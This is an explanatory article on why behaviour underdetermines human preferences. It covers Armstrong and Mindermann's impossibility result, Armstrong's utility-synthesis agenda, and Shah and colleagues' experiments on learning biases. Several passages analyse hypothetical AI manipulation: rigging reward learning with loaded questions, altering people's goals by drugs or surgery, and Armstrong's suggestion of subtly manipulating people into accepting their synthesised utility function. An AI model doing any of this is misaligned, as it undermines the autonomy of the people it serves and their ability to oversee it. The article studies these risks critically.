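# Responses to the unidentifiability of human preferences: normative assumptions and learned biases

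## Why does behaviour not reveal preferences, and what could fill the gap?

A complete record of what a person does, in every situation, does not settle what that person wants. People make mistakes, so an action alone does not show whether the person wanted its result. In the best-known treatment of the problem, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that any behaviour fits any preferences, given a suitable pattern of error. They also argued that favouring simple explanations does not help.

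The result bears on a common plan for building AI systems that serve people, which is to let the system learn what people want by watching them. The field that studies how to do this is called inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a score, such as 1 for a win at chess and −1 for a loss, and searches for behaviour that earns a high one. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the score from behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys the field alongside its counterpart in economics. Both fields rely on the assumption that people make choices that maximise expected reward. Under that assumption, the method can work at scale. The largest application Rawat and Rust know of fitted travellers' route preferences to 110 million Google Maps trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

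Describing what happens when people do not choose well requires four terms. A policy (π) describes what an agent does in every situation, and it is all the observer sees. A reward function (R) scores states or actions by how much the agent wants them, and it is what the observer tries to infer. A planner (p) is the process, including its biases, that turns a reward function into a policy. A decomposition is a pair (p, R) that produces the observed policy, so that p(R) = π.

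Most work in the field fixes the planner in advance, and the usual choice is Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that a person takes each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, a))

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in situation s, counting later consequences, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If cake is worth 2 to someone and salad 1, then at β = 1 they choose cake about 73 percent of the time. At β = 0 the choice is random, and errors become rarer as β grows. Training chatbots on human ratings relies on the same formula. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, point out that a fixed β treats every departure from a person's real preferences as uniform noise, whereas many human errors run in one direction. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues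 (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Treating the missed deadline as random noise does not settle whether the student underestimated the work or wanted to finish late.

### Any preference fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann prove (Theorem 1) that for every policy and every reward function, some planner maps that reward function to that policy. Their proof uses the planner that outputs the observed policy whatever reward function it receives. They call this trivial, but it means that behaviour alone places no restriction on the reward function.

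A person who always chooses cake over salad may like cake and choose well, or may be someone who would rather eat salad, for health, but gives in to temptation every time. Both readings predict the same behaviour perfectly, but an AI would buy cake if it acted on the first and salad if it acted on the second. The theorem also allows much stranger readings. Armstrong and Mindermann single out three degenerate decompositions, which fit the policy perfectly but give no sensible account of what the person wants.

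| Planner | Reward for cake | Reward for salad | Why the person takes cake | What an AI maximising this reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | The planner outputs "cake" whatever the reward | Anything, since all actions score the same |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | Cake has the highest immediate reward | Choose cake, and elsewhere copy whatever the person does |
| Anti-greedy | −1 | 0 | Cake has the lowest immediate reward | Choose salad, and elsewhere do anything except what the person does |

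For a single choice, the greedy decomposition coincides with "this person likes cake", but the two differ once the policy covers more situations. If the kitchen swaps the labels, the person reaches for the box marked "cake" and gets salad. The greedy decomposition still assigns that action a reward of 1, because it assigns 1 to whatever the person does. It therefore treats no action as a mistake, and an AI that maximised this reward would reproduce every mistake the person makes.

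### Why simplicity does not remove the strange readings

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simple ones. Simplicity might also be a reason to reject degenerate decompositions, if they are contrived and so take longer to describe. Armstrong and Mindermann test this with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given object.

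The shortest program for any decomposition that fits the person, sensible or not, can be extended to produce the person's policy with almost no extra code, by applying its planner to its reward function. A few more lines turn the policy into any of the three degenerate decompositions. The first needs one instruction, to ignore the reward and follow the policy. The second needs a loop and a comparison, to score 1 for what the policy prescribes and then take the highest score. The anti-greedy version adds two minus signs to the second. Each degenerate decomposition is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest decomposition of any kind.

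A similar argument applies to the negation of a sensible decomposition. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that does with a reward function R what p would do with −R. Then −p, given −R, behaves exactly as p does given R. For example, someone who loves cake and plans competently acts the same as someone who hates cake and always chooses what they want least. The two descriptions differ only by two minus signs, so description length barely helps to distinguish what a person wants most from what they want least.

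These proofs depend on an assumption about the programming language. A program's length depends on the language it is written in, and one could design a language in which the sensible decomposition is the single symbol "0". Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a "reasonable" language, meaning one in which the conversions above add no more than a small constant c to the length. They leave the size of c to intuition, and nobody has a settled account of which languages are reasonable. The assumption seems mild, since ordinary programming languages all have loops and minus signs.

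A more serious problem is that decompositions that are about equally short need not be about equally probable. A standard simplicity prior halves the weight of a hypothesis for every extra bit, so a difference of twenty bits, though tiny compared with the length of a full description of a human, changes the weight by a factor of about a million. If the sensible decomposition happened to be the shortest, a simplicity prior might still favour it by a wide margin. The case against Occam's razor therefore also depends on the claim that sensible decompositions are substantially longer than degenerate ones, which Armstrong and Mindermann label a conjecture.

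Several arguments suggest that a sensible decomposition of behaviour into preferences and biases is more complex than a degenerate one. A sensible decomposition must specify how far, and in what direction, the person departs from rationality in every situation. In anchoring experiments, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers shifted what they would pay for goods, and the shift was stronger for chocolate than for wine. Degenerate decompositions contain no such details. Judgements of rationality also vary between cultures, between people, and within one person who hears a new argument. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple recipe that extracts preferences from behaviour without finding one.

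The first of these arguments is weaker than it seems. Human behaviour is very complicated, so a complicated decomposition could still be the shortest way to generate it, just as physical laws and a starting state may be the shortest way to generate a long history of events. The evidence of disagreement is stronger. If observers who know the same behaviour disagree about which parts of it are errors, their accounts can hardly all belong to the shortest program. The conjecture is therefore plausible but unproved.

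Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that counting a program's running time leaves the indifferent planner as simple as before, and with one extra assumption the other two as well. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function does not help either, because each degenerate decomposition has one trivial half. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, observes in a note on his repost of Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. He regards it as only suggestive for regularisation in machine learning, which penalises complicated models during training.

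### How badly an AI could do

An AI that has to guess a person's preferences cannot guarantee low regret, which is the difference between what it achieves and the best it could have achieved, measured by the true reward function. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves that if an AI's reward signal may be distorted in any way, every strategy has a worst-case regret of at least half the largest regret possible. Armstrong and Mindermann apply this bound to learning preferences by treating human behaviour as a distorted signal of what the person wants.

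The cake example shows where the half comes from. Suppose one reward function gives cake 1 and salad 0, and its mirror image gives cake 0 and salad 1. Both fit the evidence. An AI that always serves cake has regret 0 if the first is true and 1 if the second is. Choosing by coin toss gives a regret of one half in both cases, and no other mixture has a lower worst-case regret. The general proof likewise pairs every reward function with its mirror image. The result covers only the worst case, so it does not show that bad outcomes are likely. Any information that favours one reward function over its mirror image weakens the result.

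### An older ambiguity that more observation can reduce

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning knew from the start that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, even when the agent is perfectly rational. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, split this older ambiguity into two parts. The first comes from the choice of units. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 lead to the same choices as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so the observer doesn't need to tell them apart. A constant reward, which makes all behaviour optimal, also belongs in this part. The second comes from seeing the agent in too few different situations. Someone who walks to a café every morning may go for the cake or for a friend who works there, and the observer can find out by watching on the friend's day off. Amin and Singh showed that an observer who can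 choose the environments can remove this second part entirely with a few experiments.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, reached a similar result for an agent that follows a Boltzmann policy. With n situations and k actions, a reward function has n × k numbers, but the policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent ones, so n remain undetermined. Also watching the same agent in a sufficiently different environment, or with a different degree of patience, recovers the reward function up to a constant.

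All of this assumes that the observer knows the planner. Amin and Singh assume that the agent is optimal, and Cao and colleagues assume that the observer even knows how noisy the agent is. If the planner is unknown, new environments only make the policy longer, and the three degenerate constructions still apply to it. As a remedy, Shah and colleagues considered assuming that a person plans in the same way across similar environments. This rules out some explanations, but a person who maximises R everywhere still behaves exactly like one who minimises −R everywhere.

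### Normative assumptions and where to put them

Choosing between explanations that fit the same behaviour requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, an assumption about what counts as a preference or as an error, which observation alone cannot supply. One example is "Someone who regrets the cake an hour later made a mistake." The regret is just more behaviour, and another observer could take it for a show of virtue by someone who enjoyed the cake and would eat it again. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of David Hume's point that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is.

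People nevertheless routinely infer each other's motives, and they often agree. The theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, so observing behaviour and favouring simple explanations cannot account for this agreement. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions that they did not learn from observation. The agreement is only partial, as the cultural differences show, but it gives some reason to think usable assumptions exist.

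A commenter on Armstrong's post argued that a few obvious normative assumptions would narrow the possibilities considerably. In the commenter's example, a person picks up a kitchen knife and makes a sandwich when they could just as easily have injured themselves, which is already grounds to discard the anti-rational reading of their behaviour. Armstrong agreed that such assumptions rule out the simplest degenerate cases. But he replied that many other wrong reward functions are still simpler than the right one, and that ruling them all out amounts to writing the right one by hand. The commenter answered that the harmful share of what remains must be much smaller than before. That is fair, but it doesn't show that the remaining reward functions are safe to maximise.

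Researchers have tried adding the missing assumption in several places. Armstrong's later proposal puts it in the definition of a preference, which it bases on a person's mental models.

More often, the assumption is about the planner. Boltzmann rationality is one such assumption. A weaker one, which Shah and colleagues used when they tried to learn the planner from data, is that people are close to optimal. Stronger assumptions can let an observer recover more. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies people who are still finding out what they like. If the observer assumes only that the person's average shortfall shrinks to zero over time, the observer can learn which option is best but not by how much. If the observer assumes instead that the person settles into Boltzmann choices with a known β, the observer can also work out the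 options' relative values from how often the person chooses each one. Horter and colleagues keep the Boltzmann formula but lower β wherever a language model flags the person's answer as shaped by a bias, so the model's standard for bias is the normative assumption. That standard is easier to accept for puzzles with a correct answer than for choices without one, such as whether to eat cake.

The third way to fill the gap is to use tasks where the observer already knows the person's rewards. These tasks show how the person errs, which helps the observer infer what the person wants in other tasks. Shah and colleagues tried this too. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) uses such data to train a model that infers rewards directly from behaviour, without describing how the person plans. Someone still has to supply the known rewards, and the person must err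 in the same way in the new tasks.

A fourth response is to change the aim. Shah's essay sequence *Value Learning* questions whether an AI needs a complete account of what a person wants.

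## Can preferences be defined by what goes on in a person's head?

If behaviour alone cannot distinguish two explanations, an observer could look at the process that produces the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, which beats anything Bob could hold except four tens, but Bob has been betting very confidently. She could fold, but she calls, which means matching his bet and comparing hands. She may want the money, or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win. The reward functions for these two motives are exact negatives of each other in this hand, and both explain the call.

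Armstrong and Mindermann then write two short programs that Alice might be following. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the chance is above one half. The other estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Anyone who could read the program would know what Alice wants. Watching her play other hands, such as one where she knows Bob's cards, would usually show this too, but that inference already relies on normative assumptions about how people act on their wishes.

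Reading the program works only if the variable labelled "chance of winning" stands for the chance of winning. Working out what internal symbols refer to is called the symbol grounding problem. It is harder with a brain, where the symbols have no labels.

### From mental models to a utility function

In June 2019 Armstrong published a research agenda that defines preferences in terms of a person's mental models. Its aim is to build a utility function that adequately represents what one person wants at one moment. The Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) presents the agenda as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which the AI does most of the inferring and people supply the assumptions, definitions and method.

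The basic unit is the partial preference, which compares situations that differ in one respect within a person's mental model. Armstrong's examples include wishing to be rich rather than poor, and not wanting to walk down an alley for fear of a mugging. Each has a weight, which measures how strongly the person holds it.

Armstrong proposes finding out what a mental model is about by looking for internal variables that predict things in the world. If a pattern of brain activity reliably tracks how much money a person has, researchers can treat that pattern as the person's symbol for wealth. Concepts also have a web of connotations, meaning other concepts that usually vary with them. Someone who prefers "natural" products may associate the word with health, tradition and low pollution, which are easier to apply in an unfamiliar setting than "natural" is.

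A person uses only a few mental models at any moment, so the agenda also includes the preferences they would form if asked. Because questions can create new preferences, Armstrong allows only "one-step hypotheticals", short questions that keep the person close to their ordinary state of mind. For example, a questioner may ask someone to imagine being in space with their family, but may not tell them a long story that could win them over. Armstrong gives less weight to answers about extreme situations, partly because people often expect a lasting satisfaction that they would not feel.

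Machine learning then groups similar preferences and extends each group to all situations. Fear of the alley might become a general aversion to violence and theft. The procedure puts the groups on a common scale, multiplies each by its weight, and adds them up. Armstrong expects the sum to produce compromises between conflicting desires. For example, an altruist with murderous tendencies could combine charity work with aggressive online gaming.

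People also have preferences about their preferences, such as "I want to be more generous". These meta-preferences raise or lower the weights of the preferences they concern. A weak meta-preference need not overrule a strong ordinary preference, so a vague wish to fit some standard of behaviour would not cancel someone's love for a particular person. Some meta-preferences concern the procedure for combining preferences, such as a philosopher's wish to give simple preferences extra weight. A default method combines these first, and the result changes how the procedure combines the rest. Armstrong has no full answer for preferences that refer to themselves, such as a simple rule that all simple rules should count for less.

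Identity preferences concern who a person is. For example, someone may want to understand black holes personally, and not be satisfied if only other people understand them. Adding these preferences up may be a mistake, because a large gain elsewhere could then outweigh the loss of something central to the person. Armstrong suggests combining them with a smoothed minimum, which stays close to the score of the least satisfied preference. If one future scores 10 and 0 on two preferences and another scores 4 on both, the first has the higher sum but the second has the higher minimum.

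The procedure is meant to correct factual mistakes but not bad values. Suppose someone wants to date a particular person because they expect to be happy and respected. The AI would record happiness and respect as the preferences, and would discourage the relationship if it would bring neither. But a selfish person would get a selfish utility function. Armstrong leaves combining different people's utility functions to separate work. *Combining individual preference utility functions* considers a weighted sum and notes the difficulty that many people have preferences about how others behave.

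### Why a utility function, and why construct it?

Armstrong accepts that human preferences are very far from a utility function. He wants one anyway because he thinks utility functions are more stable than other kinds of preference in an agent that can modify itself. He expects human preferences to become fixed before long, and would rather start from a reasonable synthesis than let them drift until they settle. Utility functions are also easier to transfer from one agent or situation to another.

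Armstrong describes the function as constructed because he knows of no method for discovering a uniquely correct one, and he thinks it would be dangerous to assume that one exists to be found. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI safety and philosophy, objected to an earlier sketch of the agenda on this point. He argued that if some moral theory is true, a procedure that serves whatever people happen to prefer might result in only a small fraction of the universe's resources being used according to that theory, which he would consider a terrible outcome. Armstrong replied that he would defer to a moral theory supported by compelling reasons, but thought it very unlikely that anyone would produce one.

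More recent critics doubt that alignment should be based on preferences at all. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, questions the common assumption that preferences are concrete expressions of values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that preferences leave out much of what human values mean, and that utility functions don't allow for the possibility that some values cannot be compared. Armstrong's agenda is less open to the objection about meaning than most, since it examines the concepts behind a choice as well as the choice itself, but the objection about comparing values applies to it directly.

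### A worked example and a sorting robot

The numbers here are illustrative. Someone prefers rest to a film by 3 and a film to work by 1, which implies that they prefer rest to work by 4. Asked directly, they prefer rest to work by only 2. No utility function fits all three answers, so a natural compromise is to choose the values r, f and w that minimise the squared errors:

(r − f − 3)² + (f − w − 1)² + (r − w − 2)², with r + f + w = 0

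| | Rest | Film | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least-squares fit to all three answers | 5/3 | −2/3 | −1 |
| The same fit after the first weight falls from 3 to 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The fit in the first row spreads the contradiction evenly, missing each answer by 2/3. A comment on the post *inferring utility functions* describes the general result that any set of comparisons splits in exactly one way into a part that comes from a utility function and a purely cyclic part. The second row applies a meta-preference. Suppose the person thinks they overrate rest when they compare it with films, and wants that comparison to count for less. With its weight reduced to 1, the three answers agree and the fit is exact.

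Armstrong tried several formulas for this step. The one in *toy model piece 1 partial preferences revisited*, which he later replaced, uses only the order of the options and spaces them evenly around zero, so it would give rest 2, film 0 and work −2 however strongly the person felt. *Full toy model for preference learning* has a later formula that does use the weights. There Armstrong applies the whole procedure to an imaginary robot that sorts blue eggs ("bleggs") and red cubes ("rubes") from a conveyor belt into bins. The robot's direct comparison of two bins conflicts with its comparisons of each bin with the floor, much as the three answers above conflict, and the formula again gives a value in between.

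The formula gave stranger results for the conveyor belt. The robot dislikes seeing a blegg move along the belt and out of the room, but it has no preference between a blegg on the belt and a blegg on the floor. When situations in one group are never compared with those in another, the formula gives both groups the same average value. If each step along the belt lowers the value by 1, a blegg's four positions on the belt and its exit from the room might score 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, whereas the common-sense values would be 0, −1, −2, −3 and −4. A robot with the formula's values would rather finish its shift with a blegg at the start of the belt than on the floor, although it originally had no preference between the two.

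When no preference compares two groups of worlds, the formula treats the groups as equal on average. This problem arises for people as well as robots. A commenter on the earlier version imagined someone with two preferences, one for more social connection when everyone's basic needs are met, and one for a good safety net when living in extreme poverty. Since neither preference compares comfort with poverty, the formula assigns the comfortable worlds and the poor ones the same average utility.

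Armstrong's robot doesn't end up with odd values because it also has a meta-preference that only the bins should matter, strong enough to reduce the weight of the belt preferences to zero. But Armstrong gave the robot that meta-preference himself. A real person might have no meta-preference that removes the particular error a formula introduces.

### Do different choices lead to different results?

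In the example above, both rows of the table rank rest over film over work, but they lead to different decisions under risk. Suppose an AI can give the person either a film for certain or a gamble that yields rest with probability p and work otherwise. The gamble is better when p exceeds 1/8 under the values in the first row, but only when p exceeds 1/2 under those in the second. How the procedure resolves a small contradiction can therefore change which option the AI should choose.

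The robot faces similar choices when purple cubes arrive. It could ignore them, count each as a fraction of a rube, or use the two spare bins for in-between objects. Each option extends its original preferences. Armstrong says the choice depends on how machine learning extends concepts, on the designer's defaults, or on the robot's meta-preferences.

Armstrong hopes that such choices will not matter much, because every reasonable version should avoid disasters. If careless extrapolation of someone's views on pain and autonomy favoured killing everyone, their strong preference against killing everyone would count against that result. This is a good reason to include as many of a person's preferences as possible. But the preference against killing everyone offers protection only if the procedure extends it correctly and gives it enough weight.

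### Unfamiliar cases

Wei Dai's main objection under the agenda concerned this kind of extension. Dai values the existence of positive conscious experiences but cannot say whether an arbitrary physical system contains a mind that is having one. People seem to settle such questions by doing philosophy, and Dai did not see how standard machine learning could do that for them. Armstrong answered that the difficulty belongs to symbol grounding, not to the later step of generalising preferences, and agreed that standard machine learning was not yet up to the task. Assigning the problem to symbol grounding does not make it easier. In the toy model, a purple object with twenty flat faces counts as closer to a rube because this robot happens to associate rubes with sharp edges, and another robot might classify it the other way. Webs of connotation give answers in unfamiliar cases, but those answers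 can depend on accidental associations.

*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* raises a related worry that an AI trained only to predict people may describe them in finer categories than the ones they think in. Today, someone who wants to be healthy and someone who wants their organs to stay as they are would choose much the same treatment. With better technology, the first might gladly become a cyborg, while the second would refuse. A commenter replied that an AI could look for cases where its candidate generalisations disagree and ask people about those. The critic doubted that people's answers would be reliable so far from everyday experience.

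The same critique compares the agenda to early image recognition, where researchers designed features by hand for years before large models with more computing power did better. People may also be a poor source of meta-preferences, according to the critique, since they often endorse principles that would be disastrous if an AI applied them literally.

Armstrong argued that even a rough approximation of the ideal utility function would rule out most disasters. For example, an AI might consider ending all meaningful human contact because contact is sometimes painful. People can see that they don't want this, so a very intelligent AI could see it too. A commenter objected that the procedure for inferring preferences is separate from the AI that later maximises the result, so it cannot use the AI's intelligence. Armstrong replied that the AI would receive a definition of the ideal function, together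 with valid ways of approximating it. This answers the objection, provided someone can write the definition precisely enough for an AI to apply it and the definition captures what people care about. Armstrong said both points needed more research.

### Does reading a brain avoid normative assumptions?

Armstrong says that counting certain mental states as preferences is itself a normative assumption, one that "the universe does not compel us" to make. The impossibility theorem concerns only behaviour, so it does not apply to a definition that also uses brain states.

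Defining preferences by mental states requires further assumptions about which mental states count. Most people are glad to have an instinctive fear of fire, many who fear flying wish they didn't, and people on a roller coaster want to feel some fear but not too much. Someone also has to decide which questions are short enough, how far to discount extreme cases, and how simple an internal variable must be, since a sufficiently contrived one can correlate with almost anything.

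The direction of a preference may be the hardest part to identify. A brain state's correlation with the world can show that it represents cake. But to show that another state means "better" and not "worse", an observer would probably check whether the person pursues the things that trigger it, which again raises the question of whether the person acts on their preferences or against them. Even so, these assumptions are more specific than "people are roughly rational", so they are easier to examine one at a time.

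### Learning preferences without steering them

An AI that learns what people want while already acting on it has a reason to influence what it learns. Armstrong and Mindermann say that an AI overrides a person's reward function when it puts the person in a situation where their behaviour leads to high regret. In an extreme case, it might use drugs or brain surgery to give someone a new goal. Even if the AI thinks the new goal is very unlikely to be what the person really wants, it can gain in expectation when that goal is extremely easy to satisfy and pursuing it sacrifices little of the old one. If the person makes mistakes, the AI can also gain by taking over their decisions to serve the person's goals better. The formalism doesn't penalise this because it doesn't represent self-determination.

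In *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (2020), Armstrong, Jan Leike, Laurent Orseau and Shane Legg set out two conditions that a safe learning process should meet. The weaker one, unriggability, requires that the AI cannot change, on average, which reward function it ends up with. For example, suppose an AI thinks a person is equally likely to want cake or salad, and would score 10 for serving a cake lover and 1 for serving a salad lover. If it asks a neutral question, its expected score is 5.5. A loaded question that makes 90 percent of people say "cake" raises this to 9.1, so the AI would ask the loaded question unless its learning process were unriggable.

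The stronger condition, uninfluenceability, requires that the reward function depend only on facts about the environment, which the AI can discover but not alter. Suppose the AI tosses a coin to pick cake or salad instead of asking. The average is still half and half, so the AI has not rigged the process, but it has learned nothing about the person. Armstrong and his co-authors prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and that the converse holds when the range of possible environments is rich enough.

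Neither condition settles which facts determine what a person wants. The 2019 agenda suggests using how the person would have answered short questions at a particular moment, which nothing the AI does later can change. But the length of that moment involves a trade-off, because a short period gives passing urges too much influence and a long one leaves more room for manipulation.

People might also reject the result. Armstrong expects that if an AI told someone "this is what you really prefer", the person would almost inevitably say no, partly because they dislike having values imposed on them. He suggests involving people in constructing the utility function and, if it seems safe, perhaps having the AI subtly manipulate them towards accepting it. A commenter asked why the AI shouldn't simply let people change the function, since anyone who discovered the manipulation would trust it less.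 The objection seems right, and manipulating people fits badly with the agenda's efforts to keep the AI from shaping their preferences.

### What became of the agenda

When Armstrong published the agenda, he gave it a "10+%" chance of leading to safe AI and a 95 percent chance of containing ideas that would be very useful for other approaches. The higher figure fits his view that more modest methods also need a simplified utility function. The follow-up work consisted mainly of toy models like the sorting robot, whose preferences Armstrong wrote himself, so it did not test whether partial preferences can be extracted from real people. The latest follow-up linked from the robot post is *A possible preference algorithm*, from April 2021. In 2022 Armstrong co-founded a company, Aligned AI, to work on how AI systems should extend learned concepts to unfamiliar situations.

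## Can human biases be learned from data?

Choosing the wrong model of human error can be dangerous, as in the case of the student who allowed a month for a two-week paper and still missed the deadline. An observer who knows that people underestimate how long tasks take can infer that the student wanted to finish on time, but one who thinks the student overvalues immediate rewards might infer that they enjoy long nights of writing. An AI that acted on the second inference could delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

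Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn them from data. They trained a neural network to model the planner, which is how a person turns wishes into actions, mistakes included. They then looked for the reward function that would make the network reproduce the person's behaviour.

### What the method assumes

The degenerate decompositions show that any reward function can fit a person's behavior if the planner can take any form, so the method needs further assumptions. Assumption 1 is that a person plans the same way in similar environments. In a 2020 interview with Daniel Filan, Shah said he could not state this formally, because a single planner can always contain a separate rule for each environment. In practice, the team used one network for all environments and relied on neural networks' tendency to learn simple functions.

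Assumption 1 does not rule out a person who minimises the negative of their apparent reward function. The team therefore also assumed either that the person is close to optimal (Assumption 2a) or that the observer knows the person's reward function for some tasks (Assumption 2b).

Assumption 2b is demanding because the observer must know how much the person wants each outcome. Filan suggested paying people in lottery tickets, since two tickets are worth twice as much as one to anyone who maximises expected utility. But people who misjudge probabilities, whose biases the method is supposed to learn, may not value tickets that way.

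### How gradient descent finds a reward function

The network imitates value iteration, a standard algorithm for finding optimal behaviour. Value iteration starts with a guess about how good each action is and improves it by repeating one update:

Q(s, a) ← r(s, a) + γ · Σ T(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward, T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in situation s leads to situation s′, and γ sets how much weight later rewards get. The sum runs over possible next situations, and the maximum over the actions available there. On a grid, each repetition spreads information about a reward to neighbouring squares.

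A value iteration network performs these updates in its layers. Since a move on a grid leads only to a nearby square, the network can compute the sum with a convolution, the operation that image-recognition networks apply to neighbouring pixels. Another standard layer takes the maximum. The convolution's weights encode where the planner expects each move to lead, so different weights can represent different expectations, such as those of someone who underestimates how often accidents happen.

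Every step is differentiable, so researchers can calculate how a small change in any weight or reward would alter the predicted actions. Suppose the person goes left where the network gave that move a probability of 30 percent. The error is −log 0.3, or about 1.2. Gradient descent makes many small changes that reduce this error. Researchers can use it to learn the planner by holding the rewards fixed and changing the weights, or to infer what the person wants by holding the weights fixed and changing the rewards. In the second case, it might raise the reward of a square on the left.

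Shah and colleagues combined these operations in two algorithms:

- **Algorithm 1 (known rewards)** trains the planner on 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards. It then freezes the planner and infers the rewards behind 1,000 others.
- **Algorithm 2 (near-optimal start)** first trains the planner to imitate an optimal agent in 7,000 simulated tasks. It uses this planner to make a first estimate of the rewards behind 8,000 demonstrations, and then adjusts the planner and the rewards together.

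Algorithm 2 does not force the planner to stay near-optimal. Shah reasoned that training that starts from an optimal planner would probably not end at one that seeks the worst outcome. Filan objected that the strength of the near-optimality assumption then depends on how long training lasts and how large its steps are. He suggested penalising distance from the optimal planner instead, and Shah agreed that this seemed better.

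### What the experiments found

The demonstrators were simulated agents moving around random grids of 14 by 14 squares. Seven squares carried rewards or penalties, and the agents sometimes slipped sideways when they moved. One demonstrator was optimal and five were biased.

Two of the biased demonstrators discounted the future hyperbolically. Such people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but may take the $100 on day 30. The "naive" version did not foresee its change of mind, so it could stop at a small reward on its way to a large one. The "sophisticated" version foresaw the temptation and took a longer, more dangerous route to avoid the small reward. A myopic demonstrator planned only a few steps ahead, an overconfident one underestimated the risk of slipping, and an underconfident one overestimated it.

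Each of the six also had a noisy version that chose actions by the Boltzmann formula. Every experiment used 8,000 demonstrations, and the team averaged results over ten runs with different random seeds.

The team scored each inferred reward function by calculating the best policy for it and measuring what share of the maximum true reward that policy earned. Shah told Filan that the score depended mainly on finding the square with the highest reward. The score is therefore a fairly lenient test of whether the rest of the reward function is right.

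| Planner used to infer rewards | Reward, demonstrators without noise | Reward, noisy demonstrators | Reward, all twelve | Actions predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to assume optimality | 87% | 47% | 67.0% | 59% |
| Network trained to assume Boltzmann rationality | 75% | 85% | 79.7% | 59% |
| Network learned from known rewards | 87% | 92% | 89.5% | 60% |
| Network learned from a near-optimal start | 87% | 86% | 86.4% | 61% |
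| Network learned jointly with rewards, no such start | 3% | 3% | 2.6% | 69% |
| Exact planner | 96% | 48% | 71.9% | 24% |

On average, both algorithms beat both fixed assumptions. Most of their advantage over assuming optimality came from the noisy demonstrators. For demonstrators without noise, the network that assumed optimality did as well as the two algorithms, perhaps because a biased agent that eventually reaches the best square still shows which square is best. The two noisy hyperbolic discounters provide the best evidence that a network learned a systematic bias. Algorithm 1 earned almost 99 percent on these, against about 76 percent for the network that assumed Boltzmann rationality.

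Shah had expected known rewards to help much more than they did. Algorithm 1's lead over Algorithm 2 comes entirely from the same two demonstrators. On the other ten, Algorithm 2 averaged slightly higher, at 88.4 percent against 87.7. This is less surprising given that the researchers chose the demonstrators, and most were close to optimal.

### Good predictions, useless rewards

Without the near-optimal start, joint training earned 2.6 percent of the maximum reward. A random reward function would earn about zero, because rewards and penalties were roughly balanced. Yet this version predicted actions better than any other method for all twelve demonstrators. The test kept the rewards but moved the walls, so the network had not just memorised routes. It had found a planner and a reward function that together predicted behaviour well, but the reward function was useless as a guide to what the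 demonstrator wanted.

The exact planner, by contrast, predicted only 26 percent of the optimal demonstrator's actions but recovered rewards worth 98.1 percent of the maximum. Prediction scores were modest for every method, partly because several actions are often equally good. Still, choosing the method with the best predictions would have meant choosing the one that recovered almost nothing. The impossibility theorem allows this outcome, and an ordinary training procedure produced it here.

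### Does approximate planning cost more than learning biases gains?

Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning biases is small compared with the loss from using a neural network as a planner. They base this on the case of an optimal demonstrator, in which the exact planner earned 98.1 percent and the learned planners earned about 87 percent.

The full results support this conclusion less strongly. The loss on the optimal demonstrator was about 11 percentage points. Averaged over all demonstrators, learning gained 7 to 10 points over assuming Boltzmann rationality and 19 to 23 over assuming optimality, so the benefit is at least comparable to the loss.

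The exact planner also averaged only 71.9 percent, because it did badly on four noisy demonstrators. It earned 8.7 percent on the noisy versions of the optimal and overconfident agents and about 48 percent on the noisy hyperbolic discounters. The network that assumed optimality failed on the same four. Exact calculation helped when the model of the person was roughly right, but it could not make up for a wrong model. Measuring how much approximation hurt performance on noisy demonstrators would have required an exact planner that modelled their noise, and the paper reports no such test.

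These figures reflect the differentiable planners of 2019. A better network could reduce the approximation loss, but it would still need Assumption 2a or 2b.

The experiments involved no real people. Shah and colleagues call Assumption 1 very strong, because people probably have different biases in different kinds of tasks. Filan pointed out that many human errors come from false beliefs about the world, whereas this method attributes all error to the planner. Shah replied that a planner can include distorted beliefs about the world, and the overconfident demonstrator is an example. But that demonstrator's distortion is the same in every task, while a real person may be wrong about only some situations.

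### Errors that fade with experience

Three papers from 2026 study more specific kinds of error. Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider people who choose badly at first because they are still learning what they like, such as a viewer who tries several genres before finding that they love thrillers. The observer sees which films the viewer chooses but not how much the viewer enjoys each one.

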